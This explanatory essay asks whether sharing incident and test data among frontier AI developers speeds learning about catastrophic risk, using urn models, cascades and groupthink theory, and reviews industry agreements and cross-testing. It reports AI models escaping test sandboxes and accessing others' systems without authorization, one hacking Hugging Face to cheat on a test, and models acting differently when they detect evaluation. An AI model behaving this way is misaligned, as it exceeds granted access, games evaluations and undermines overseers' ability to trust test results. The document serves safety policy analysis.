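# Does sharing incident and test data between AI developers speed learning about a common danger, or fix a wrong consensus about safety?

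## What AI developers learn from one another, and by what channels

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They compete for customers, but they all face the danger that an advanced system might escape human control or help somebody cause mass harm. Nobody knows how large that danger is. It is a shared hazard, meaning that it affects every developer, whichever one triggers it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of the race between developers, assumes that a catastrophe starting at any one lab destroys what every lab had at stake.

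Each developer tests its own models, monitors its own users and investigates its own accidents, and much of what it learns about this hazard stays inside the company. Since early 2025, the leading American developers have set up or promised several ways to share some of these findings.

The case for sharing incident and test data is that each company holds only a fraction of the evidence and would know more if it saw all of it. The case against draws on economics and the philosophy of science, where researchers have modelled people who learn by watching one another. In some models a large group learns no faster than a small one, in others it learns more slowly than it otherwise would, and in a few it settles permanently on a wrong view. Slow learning takes time that developers may not have. A permanent mistake about a catastrophic danger is much worse, but an argument that sharing slows learning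 does not show that it causes such mistakes.

### Learning from an urn

Suppose an urn contains either 60% or 40% red balls, and the rest are white. Nobody can look inside, but a developer can draw a ball, note its colour and put it back. The 60% urn represents a world in which present safeguards would fail against advanced AI, and the 40% urn represents one in which they would hold. Each draw is a test or an incident, and a red ball is evidence that the safeguards would fail.

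Start from even odds, 1 to 1. A red ball comes up with probability 0.6 from the dangerous urn and 0.4 from the safe one, so it is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, tells the developer to multiply the odds of danger by that ratio. After one red ball they stand at 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. A white ball divides the odds by 1.5. One red and one white therefore cancel, and only the surplus matters. After r red balls and w white ones,

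odds of danger = 1.5^(r − w) to 1.

A surplus of four reds gives about 5 to 1, or 84%. A surplus of ten gives about 58 to 1, or 98%.

A developer that draws one ball and believes the colour it sees will be wrong 40% of the time. One that draws 11 times and goes with the majority will be wrong about 25% of the time, and with 101 draws the figure is about 2%. The speed of learning is how fast this chance of error falls as evidence accumulates. If 11 developers had each drawn once and could all see one another's balls, each one's chance of error would fall from 40% to about 25% without another test. Economists use this case of pooled signals as the benchmark for any real arrangement.

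The calculation assumes that the draws are independent and that everyone agrees on how much evidence a red ball provides, but neither assumption is guaranteed to hold in AI testing.

What one developer knows can reach another in several forms. A signal is a piece of evidence about the hazard that one developer obtains. OpenAI obtained one when a model under test reached beyond its test environment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists this incident among a series of company disclosures. An action is a visible decision, such as releasing, delaying or restricting a model. When Google releases a new version of its Gemini model, a competitor may infer that Google thought the model safe enough to sell, but cannot tell from the release alone what Google tested or how close the model came to failing.

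A verdict is a conclusion given without its evidence. A developer gives a verdict when it announces that a new model is "below the risk threshold" for biological weapons but leaves out the scores. A report describes an incident or test and includes at least some of the evidence for the verdict. Anthropic issued a report when it disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from evaluation environments and then accessed other organisations' systems without authorization. Readers learned what the models did and in what setting, and could draw conclusions that Anthropic had not drawn.

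In the urn example, a competitor learns more from a developer's draws than from its conclusion alone. Suppose the developer draws two white balls and one red. If it reports the draws, a competitor can calculate that the odds are exactly 1.5 to 1 in favour of the safe urn. If it announces only "probably safe", a competitor who knows there were three draws can infer that most of the balls were white. That happens 64.8% of the time with the safe urn and 35.2% of the time with the dangerous one, so the announcement multiplies the odds in favour of the safe urn by 1.84. It has the same effect if all three balls were white, although the full evidence would then multiply the odds by 3.4. The announcement therefore leaves the competitor too confident of safety if one ball was red, and not confident enough if all three were white. A competitor who does not know how many balls the developer drew, or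 how sure it had to be before it said "safe", cannot calculate the factor at all.

A company's actions are even harder to interpret, since it may release a model because a rival just did. Economists have proved theorems about how slowly a group can learn when its members see only one another's actions.

### Open publication and the Frontier Model Forum

The most visible channel is publication. Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a document that describes the tests they ran, some of the results and the safeguards they added. Anyone, including rivals, can read it, but the developer decides what goes in, so a single card can cover one danger in detail and give only a conclusion about another. Developers also publish some findings separately. Anthropic has published several jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards, and OpenAI issues threat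 intelligence reports about people who misuse its models.

Some evidence is too dangerous to publish, because a working jailbreak for questions about pathogens is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. One channel for such material is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body launched in July 2023 to build trusted ways of sharing safety information among companies, governments and others. In March 2025 all its member firms signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement, open only to members. By then the Forum had spent a year working with the firms' experts and lawyers on scope and legal protections, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It had also tested the idea on already public material by alerting researchers at other firms to Anthropic's jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports.

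The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws in a model. Examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and data poisoning, which means corrupting the material a model learns from.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it, with information about the likely attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. Examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

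Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, strengthening safeguards, designing evaluations and red-team exercises (in which testers attack a model to find its faults), and generating training data to close a known safety gap. The restriction makes commercial sense because a firm that tells its rivals what a new model can do reveals something about its research, and would presumably share less if they were free to build products on it.

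These categories fit misuse by outsiders better than loss of control. A model that breaks out of its test environment without being told to could be classed as a weakness or as evidence of autonomy, but the Forum mentions autonomy only as the last example in the last category. The categories also fit evidence of problems better than reassuring results. A test that finds nothing wrong reveals neither a vulnerability nor a threat, and it counts as information about a capability of concern only if that category is read broadly.

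That matters because a firm can learn little about the danger from red balls without knowing the number of draws. Five reds in five draws put the odds at about 7.6 to 1 in favor of danger, five in ten leave them even, and five in fifteen put them at about 7.6 to 1 against it. A firm can fix a specific flaw using only the red ball, but it also needs the white ones to estimate how large the hazard is.

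Two public accounts cover the first year of the agreement. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their work on making models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that either a student or an attacker might ask. In the May brief the Forum called the results promising and credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

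Neither account gives any figures, whether for the number of items shared, in total or by each firm, or for how many flaws anyone fixed and how quickly. The list of publications on the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, which runs to May 2026, includes only these two documents and the original announcement. The public therefore has a verdict on the first year but no figures to check it against. The verdict may well be right, since a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's, and a shared collection of such tricks would be useful unless it was badly run. But outsiders cannot tell whether the firms share information often or only occasionally. Keeping the jailbreaks themselves secret is easy to defend, but it is harder to see how publishing the number of them would help an attacker.

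### Sharing, reporting and responding

Much of the May brief is about terminology. The Forum complains that people use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably and then design rules that serve none of the three purposes well.

Information sharing, in its usage, is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It needs no triggering event, runs in several directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting is a company's formal, one-way notice to a government body that an event meeting a set definition has occurred. A law or an order usually requires it. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it in real time. The affected developer's own technical, legal and security staff do most of this work.

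For learning between developers, the important difference between information sharing and incident reporting is who receives the evidence. Information sharing can give it directly to a rival's researchers, while incident reporting gives it to an official, and other developers learn from it only if the official passes it on.

The distinction also determines which channel near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, go through. The Forum expects many near misses, anomalies and other early warnings to fall below the threshold for a formal notice, and thinks voluntary channels suit them better. It argues that if definitions are too broad, authorities will receive so many notices that they miss the serious ones, and that if joining a sharing forum can itself trigger a legal duty to report, firms "will rationally limit what they share". It also worries that too many items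 shared voluntarily without context or obvious relevance will become noise for recipients.

This argument is reasonable, but one would expect the Forum to make it, since its members would have to file the notices. If designers of reporting rules follow it, much of the early evidence about a hazard that has not yet caused a catastrophe will be shared through the voluntary channel, about which the Forum has published no numbers.

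### The moves of autumn 2026

AI developers' cooperation on safety became public in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, posted an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems so that researchers could better understand the threats. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon endorsed it. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, though two senators had proposed a narrow waiver for sharing information about loss of control and a few other dangers.

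The three companies also discussed a more permanent arrangement, an AI safety standards body. The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that these discussions began before Amodei's essay, which urged developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. In a follow-up, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, people familiar with the plan said the body would operate without government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

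Unlike the FMF agreement, a standards body would settle how to measure dangerous capabilities or, in terms of the urn, what counts as a red ball. If two developers measure these capabilities in the same way, each can interpret the other's scores, which makes it easier to combine evidence. But a standard does not itself transfer scores between developers, and if they all run the same test, they will all miss whatever it misses.

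On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The two-page document creates no new legal requirements. Mascellino reported that Trump described it as morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

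Each signatory agreed to set up four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work, and the third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives all the findings and ensures that the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices.

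As reported, the Accord contains no commitment to share incidents or test results with other developers. The detailed account of its terms in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists none. Gan, who reviews the provisions to model their effects, adds that the Accord has no penalties and doesn't require the companies to publish audit results.

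Under these terms, evidence moves up within each firm, from engineers to auditors to directors. The four layers follow from the signatories' premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The regular meetings are the only place where firms might share evidence with one another. The companies could compare incidents there, but they have promised only that the meetings will produce standards.

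These arrangements have only some members in common. In May 2026 the Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the Accord, while xAI and Nvidia signed it but do not belong to the Forum. No Chinese developer takes part in either. The Forum says it intends to try voluntary sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. Until that happens, xAI can choose to tell the safety teams at the Forum's six members about a jailbreak or an escape it discovers, but there is no agreed channel for doing so.

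## The case that sharing speeds learning

People who want AI developers to share more evidence argue that even a careful company learns slowly on its own. It often discovers a flaw only when the flaw causes trouble, and its testers mostly look for failures they have already imagined. With other developers' evidence, it could estimate the danger more precisely and fix a flaw that has so far hurt only a competitor. People who make different assumptions could also test its models. The gain in precision is the easiest of these benefits to calculate.

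### How quickly pooled evidence reduces error

Suppose a developer has to decide whether its safeguards would hold or fail against advanced AI, and obtains one independent signal a month. After t months, its chance of deciding wrongly falls roughly as

exp(−r t),

where exp is the exponential function and r is a constant that measures how informative each signal is. Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014), in *Rational Groupthink*, take this classical result from statistics as their starting point and extend it to a group. If n developers each obtain one signal a month and everyone sees all of them, each developer has n × t signals after t months, and the chance of error falls roughly as

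exp(−n r t).

Six developers that pool everything therefore know as much after two months as one of them alone would know after a year. Full pooling is also the most that sharing can achieve, since no arrangement can give a group more than all of its evidence. Most of *Rational Groupthink* is about groups that fall far short of this limit because their members see one another's actions but not one another's evidence.

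The value of r depends on the kind of signal. Suppose each signal is a test score that varies along a bell curve (a normal distribution). The average score is higher if the safeguards would fail than if they would hold. Call the gap between the two averages d, and let the standard deviation, the usual measure of random spread, be σ in both cases. Starting from even odds, the developer should average its scores and choose whichever possibility has the nearer mean. It errs when chance pushes its average past the midpoint, which is a distance d/2 from the true mean. An average of t scores has a standard deviation of σ/√t, so the midpoint is

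(d/2) ÷ (σ/√t) = d√t / 2σ

standard deviations away. The chance that a normal variable lands more than x standard deviations out on one side falls roughly as exp(−x²/2). Putting d√t / 2σ in place of x gives exp(−d²t / 8σ²), and so

r = d² / 8σ².

The speed of learning thus depends on the square of the ratio of the gap to the noise. If d equals one standard deviation, r is 0.125. A developer that runs one such test will be wrong 31% of the time, and six that pool one test each will be wrong 11% of the time. After four tests each, the chance of error is 16% for one developer alone and 0.7% for the six together. (These values are exact, while the exponential formula describes only how the chance of error shrinks in the long run.) For the urn's red and white balls, r is only about 0.02, so six developers that pool their draws learn about as fast as one developer running this test alone.

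Because of the square in the formula, halving the noise in a test speeds up learning as much as pooling results among four developers. Sharing a better method can therefore be worth more than sharing results. Anthropic has released Petri, an open-source tool for testing whether models behave as intended, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built on it. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute wanted more realistic tests because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. It therefore added a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. A dangerous model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will score much like a safe one, which makes d smaller, so a more realistic test increases d for everyone who uses it.

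### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The formula covers a choice between two known possibilities. But with the worst failures, developers are often trying to estimate how frequently a model might fail in use when it has never failed in testing.

Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times without a failure. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of such a clean record would be about 5% (0.997^1000), and at any higher rate it would be lower. Statisticians therefore call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 1,000 runs cannot establish that. The bound after N clean runs is about 3/N, so if six developers pool 6,000 clean runs, it falls to about 0.05%. Over a million uses, pooling reduces the number of failures each developer has to allow for from up to 3,000 to up to about 500.

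Pooling also raises the chance of seeing a rare failure. If a model fails once in 2,000 runs, a developer that runs it 1,000 times has a 39% chance of seeing a failure, while six developers that each run it 1,000 times have a 95% chance between them. On average, two or three of the six would see it. The others would see no failures and, without sharing, would have no reason to worry.

Both results assume that the runs are independent and that all six developers' models have the same failure rate. If the rates differ, the 0.05% bound applies only to their average. If one model failed 0.3% of the time and the other five never failed, the pooled record would be just as likely to show no failures as if all six failed 0.05% of the time.

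This benefit is limited even when the assumptions hold. Halving the bound takes twice as many clean runs, so the group would need 60,000 to bring it down to 0.005%. If developers could tolerate at most one failure in a hundred million uses, they would need about 300 million clean runs. Pooling among six companies helps a great deal with failures that happen once in a few thousand runs, but much less with failures so rare that all six together are unlikely to see one.

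### Warnings before a failure repeats

Reporting a single incident can prevent accidents at other developers if they hear of it in time. Imagine six developers whose models all have the same hidden flaw, which causes accidents at random at each company, on average once a year. The first accident will come after about two months on average. If that company warns the others and they can fix the flaw at once, there will be only one accident. If nobody shares, each developer will learn of the flaw only from its own accident, and the last of the six will learn of it after almost two and a half years on average.

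Real warnings have limited effect, because a developer told that a rival's model misbehaved still has to find out why. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, therefore emphasises investigation. It lists several recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into other companies' systems, or tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. In one, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited, and they left important questions open, but GovAI thinks they still identified concrete lessons about what developers must change.

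An OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test, and Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Because the incidents are similar, they are a good test of the argument that sharing speeds learning. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes experiments for anyone with full access to the OpenAI model. In one, researchers would tell the model that OpenAI staff were watching its progress closely and see whether its behaviour changed, which would help show whether it knew that OpenAI did not want it to attack the platform. The post suggests that such experiments could also help explain what Claude did. If the OpenAI and Claude models misbehaved for the same reason, an investigation at one company would save the other much of the work. So far this is only a proposal, and the causes may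 differ.

The case for sharing warnings is perhaps strongest when the danger comes from outside, since a hacker who fails at one company can try the same method at the next. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the most useful work in AI security, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, government officials and other experts. "Advance information and incident sharing" came second for importance, behind only a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The proposal is for dedicated, trusted systems that carry threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons between AI labs, the rest of industry and government. Gekker and colleagues argue that a few private labs now develop most advanced AI and face threats from nation states that no company can handle alone. They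 also want governments to give the labs classified information about attackers, which the labs could not get by sharing only with one another.

These rankings record expert opinion, and the paper's executive summary gives no measurement of how much sharing has reduced attacks. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and auditing to AI labs, and the paper discloses that some recommendations could expand Irregular's market. Incident sharing is not among the recommendations named in that disclosure, so the conflict of interest gives little reason to discount its ranking.

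*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting adverse events, meaning harms that occur after a model's release. The report, which followed a request from Governor Gavin Newsom for advice on governing generative AI, bases this recommendation on the ground that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. Existing regulators could use these adverse event reports to see which risks they already have the power to address and where they might need new authority.

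Bommasani and colleagues also argue, using the history of the internet as an example, that early choices about a technology's design and governance can shape it for decades. This is another reason to care about speed, because even a correct lesson that arrives two years late may come after companies and governments have built around the mistake. But the report's summary is mainly about what companies should tell governments and the public. It supports exchange between rivals only indirectly, because rivals can read whatever becomes public.

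### When rivals test each other's models

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues find that AI companies have not settled on norms of transparency and still disclose little in important areas, including how they test models before release. They recommend third-party evaluation, with legal protection for the evaluators. A rival developer acting as the third party would have commercial reasons to find fault, but it would also have tests, staff and experience that few other outsiders can match.

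OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It reached the Claude models through a public API, the interface that outside programmers use. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models because these would have blocked some of the tests. They wanted to learn what kinds of bad behaviour the models might attempt in deliberately difficult situations, not how often they misbehave in ordinary use.

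The Claude models did well when a user's requests conflicted with higher-ranking instructions. In one test, the model had to keep a password secret while users tried to trick it, and both Claude models matched o3's perfect score. They were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time and were still often wrong when they answered. o3 and o4-mini refused less often, but they invented more facts. In tests for scheming, Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates overall.

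Anthropic used simulated scenarios to test models for misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. The o3 model was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to cooperate with misuse, even giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

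Much of what OpenAI said it learned from Anthropic's tests confirmed what it already knew or believed. The tests supported its view that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are generally safer. They also found weaknesses, such as sycophancy and cooperation with misuse, that OpenAI was already working on. Some scenarios, including ones about whistleblowing and what Anthropic called "Bizarre Behavior", went beyond OpenAI's usual tests. But OpenAI listed no serious flaw that was new to it, so its list is weak evidence that outside testers find problems a developer has missed.

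Confirmation still has some value. In the urn example, a second red ball raises the probability of danger from 60% to 69%, although it only repeats the first result. The companies also agreed less about reasoning models than press coverage suggested. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that both had found such models resistant to jailbreaks. Yet in one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests the Claude models did better with reasoning off, and Opus 4 did worse on scheming with it on. Readers could see these exceptions because OpenAI had published detailed results.

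The exercise gave Anthropic a competitor's measurements of Claude's vulnerability to jailbreaks and its tendency to refuse to answer. It also exposed problems with the tests. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. In another test, OpenAI used attacks on Claude that human testers had found by working on particular OpenAI models, and it acknowledged that Claude would be expected to do well under those conditions. Resisting an attack designed for another developer's model is weaker evidence than it seems, so anyone who pools such results should give them less weight.

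OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the exercise in which they tested each other's AI, but Anthropic expected such closely coordinated efforts to be "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio" (eWeek, *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*).

No second round appears to have followed, although the companies nearly agreed to one. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported on the talks in September 2026. According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. They would run a series of tests on each other's models for vulnerabilities and potential dangers, and each would promise not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays an account that the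 companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Elon Musk has since made a similar proposal, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

Even if the companies had signed, the agreement would have covered only models already on sale, so either company could have warned the other about a dangerous flaw only after the public had access to the model.

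## The case that watching others' decisions slows learning

Developers that do not share evidence can still learn by watching one another's actions, which requires no agreement or lawyers. Economists have studied this kind of learning since the early 1990s. In their models, a group can waste most of its evidence even when every member reasons perfectly, because members begin to act alike and their actions then reveal little about what each privately knows.

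### A cascade, choice by choice

Suppose that developers decide one after another whether to release a new kind of model. Each privately draws one ball from the same urn, which is 60% red if present safeguards would fail (the dangerous urn) and 40% red if they would hold (the safe urn). The urn is the dangerous one, but the developers don't know this. Each developer sees every earlier decision but not the earlier balls. It releases its model if the safe urn seems more likely, and holds back if the dangerous urn does. If the two seem equally likely, it decides by the colour of its own ball.

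- The first developer draws white and releases. Everyone can tell that its ball was white, since it would have held back on a red one.
- The second also draws white and releases. Had it drawn red, the two balls would have cancelled and it would have held back, so everyone can read its ball too.
- The third draws red. It knows of two white balls and one red, which puts the odds of danger at 1.5^(1 − 2), or 0.67 to 1. That is a probability of 40%, so it releases.
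- The fourth sees three releases, but it knows that the third developer would have released whatever it drew. It can count only the first two balls, so it too releases whatever it draws.

The fifth developer and all later ones are in the same position. This is an information cascade, a run of identical choices in which each newcomer rationally ignores its private evidence and copies earlier choices. Abhijit Banerjee described this behavior in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

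With this urn, the first two balls are both red 36% of the time and both white 16% of the time. Otherwise they cancel, and the third developer starts afresh. The group ends up in a wrong cascade with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31%, and it has entered a cascade by the tenth decision 97% of the time. A developer that relied only on its own ball would be wrong 40% of the time, so watching others helps a little. But if 101 developers pooled their balls, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time, while the last of 101 developers that see only one another's decisions is wrong 31% of the time.

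A wrong cascade in this game lasts for ever if nothing disturbs it, but it is easy to upset because it rests on only two white balls. However many developers have released, an outsider who understands the game should put the chance of danger at 31%, the figure those two balls justify. If somebody published a single red ball after the hundredth release, that figure would rise to 40%. The next developer to draw red would then put the chance at 50% and hold back.

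The wrong consensus is permanent only if the balls are all equally weak evidence. If each signal is instead a test score that varies along a bell curve, a developer will occasionally get a score extreme enough to outweigh any number of earlier decisions, and the group will eventually reach the truth, though very slowly. According to *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* (2017), the logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth grows in proportion to the number of developers, t, when each can see all earlier signals, but only in proportion to √(log t) when each sees only earlier decisions. Doubling that logarithm requires doubling the number of developers in the first case and raising it to the fourth power in the second, so a group of ten would have to grow to 20 or to 10,000.

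### Developers that decide again and again

Real developers release many models and test them all the time, which gives them chances to correct a mistake. A game in which each player draws one ball and makes one decision leaves those chances out. *Rational Groupthink*, by Harel and colleagues, uses a model in which players repeatedly get new evidence and make new decisions.

The model has two possible states of the world, such as "the safeguards would hold" and "the safeguards would fail", and the true state does not change. In every period, each agent receives a new private signal about the state, picks one of a finite number of actions, and then sees what all the others picked. The signals are independent of one another given the true state. No single signal is conclusive, and agents keep receiving them whatever actions they pick.

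The agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the best action for the current period, never a worse one to teach the others or draw information out of them. Each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and the truth, so the agents do not compete. Harel and colleagues have in mind people like theatre owners in different cities, who set the price of a new show and watch the prices charged elsewhere.

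Each agent would eventually find the truth from its own signals alone, so the theorem is about speed. It shows that after t periods an agent's chance of taking the wrong action is at least roughly

exp(−R t),

where R does not depend on the number of agents. R is the average amount by which one signal moves the logarithm of the odds towards the truth (or the smaller of two such averages, if it differs between the two states). For the bell-curve test scores introduced earlier, with a gap of d between the averages and a spread of σ, R comes to d²/2σ². A lone developer learns at the rate r = d²/8σ², exactly a quarter of that.

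Four developers that pooled their signals would therefore learn at the rate R, and no number of developers that see only actions can learn faster. In the version published in 2021, Harel and colleagues state a stronger result for normal signals, that any number of agents that see only actions will always learn more slowly than four that share their signals. Since n developers that pooled everything would learn n times as fast as one, seeing only actions conveys at most 4/n of the information, which is 50% for eight developers and 4% for a hundred. Other kinds of signal have their own constant in place of four, and for the urn's red and white balls it is also just under four.

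For a group as small as the frontier AI developers, 4/n is generous. An earlier version of the paper by Harel and colleagues gives a tighter limit for normal signals, which simplifies to 4n/(√n + 1)² times the speed of one developer alone:

| Developers | Speed if they pool signals | Speed if they see only actions, at most | Share of the information that gets through, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.37 | 69% |
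| 6 | 6 | 2.02 | 34% |
| 8 | 8 | 2.18 | 27% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.31 | 3% |

If d equals one standard deviation and each developer runs the test once a month, a lone developer's chance of error falls by about 12% a month in the long run. It falls by at most 22% a month for six developers that watch one another's actions, and by 53% a month for six that pool their scores.

### Why a wrong consensus outlasts the evidence against it

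Suppose six developers each draw one ball a month from the dangerous urn, and in the first month five draw white and one draws red. The five release and the other holds back, so everyone can infer all six draws and count four more whites than reds. In the second month, a developer that draws red still counts three more whites than reds, so it releases. All six release whatever they draw, so nobody can learn from those decisions what the others drew. The same happens in months three and four, because even a developer that draws three reds in a row still counts more whites than reds.

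In month five, a developer that had drawn four reds in a row since the start would consider the two urns equally likely and would hold back. If nobody holds back, each developer knows that none of the other five has drawn four reds. The probability that a given developer has not done so is 97% with the safe urn and 87% with the dangerous one. Seeing that none of the five held back therefore multiplies the odds of safety by about 1.76, which is more than drawing another white ball would. To hold back now, a developer needs a surplus of six reds, where four was enough before. Since each has drawn at least one white by now, none can reach that surplus before month nine.

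By the end of month eight, the six have drawn 42 balls since the first month, on average about 24 red and 18 white. Pooled, these draws would outweigh the early whites and point to danger, yet all six are still releasing. Such a bad start, with five or more of the first six balls white, happens only about 4% of the time with the dangerous urn. But Harel and colleagues worked out how often long runs of error occur, and found them common enough to limit how fast the whole group learns.

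Their proof looks at the worst case, which they call rational groupthink, where every agent has been wrong in every period so far. Any given agent is wrong in this case, so its chance of error is at least the chance of the case occurring. That chance is hard to calculate in general because each agent's choice depends on what it thinks the others believe, including what they believe about it. The calculation is simpler while the wrong consensus holds, because every agent sees the same unanimous agreement and will disagree only if its private evidence exceeds a threshold that is the same for all. The worst case therefore happens exactly when the private evidence of all n agents has stayed below that shared threshold, and given the truth, each agent's evidence is independent of the others'.

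It remains to find the bar. If it were very high, almost anyone's evidence would stay under it, so the others' failure to dissent would be weak evidence and a developer could reasonably dissent on less. If it were very low, the lack of dissent would be strong evidence and would push the bar up. In the long run these effects balance, and the bar rises by a fixed amount β in each period, given by

β = (n − 1) × λ(β).

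Here λ(β) measures how fast it becomes unlikely that one agent's evidence is still below a bar rising at rate β. The silence of each of the n − 1 other agents adds λ(β) per period to the case for the wrong action.

With normal signals, the bar for dissent rises 42% as fast as a developer's evidence for the truth does on average when there are six developers, and 82% as fast when there are a hundred. The figure is always below 100%, so someone's private evidence eventually passes the bar and they dissent. But because the bar keeps rising, in the paper's model a wrong consensus that has lasted long enough almost certainly means that every developer is taking the wrong action despite having private evidence that strongly favours the right one. This is because evidence that has stayed below the bar for a long time is most likely only just below it, as that is the least improbable way to stay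 there, and by then the bar is far above zero.

This theorem is about the distant future, and developers might care more about next year. Harel and colleagues also simulated the early periods, making each agent's signals weaker in larger groups so that the group's total evidence per period stayed the same. In period 10, agents that saw each other's decisions but not each other's signals were wrong about 14% of the time, whether the group had 40 members or 100. With public signals, they would have been wrong 0.07% of the time. By period 30, three agents that shared their signals did better than 40 that saw only each other's decisions, and five did better than 100. When an agent chose wrongly, its own signals favoured the right action 57% of the time.

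They also proved that, in this set-up, a large enough group will almost certainly follow the first period's majority for any given number of periods. That majority is right at most 84% of the time. During those periods, what the agents learn after the first stays private and does not improve their decisions.

Still, the consensus in the groupthink model eventually breaks, unlike the cascade in the urn game. Each developer in the urn game has only one ball, which is too weak to outweigh the two that started the cascade. In the groupthink model, each developer's private evidence keeps growing until one of them has enough to act on. AI developers are more like those in the groupthink model as long as they keep testing for a danger that they have all concluded is small. In the model, signals arrive whatever anyone believes, but a company that stopped testing for loss of control because nobody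 else seemed worried would stop gathering the evidence that could break the consensus.

### Sparser networks and more patient agents

The proof assumes that every agent sees every other agent and ignores the future. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2023) drops both assumptions. Its agents see only their neighbours, in any network where a chain of observation leads from each agent to every other. They may care about the future, so an agent can make a worse choice today to get more information from its neighbours later. The model also allows more than two states of the world. The speed of learning still has an upper limit that depends only on the quality of the private signals.

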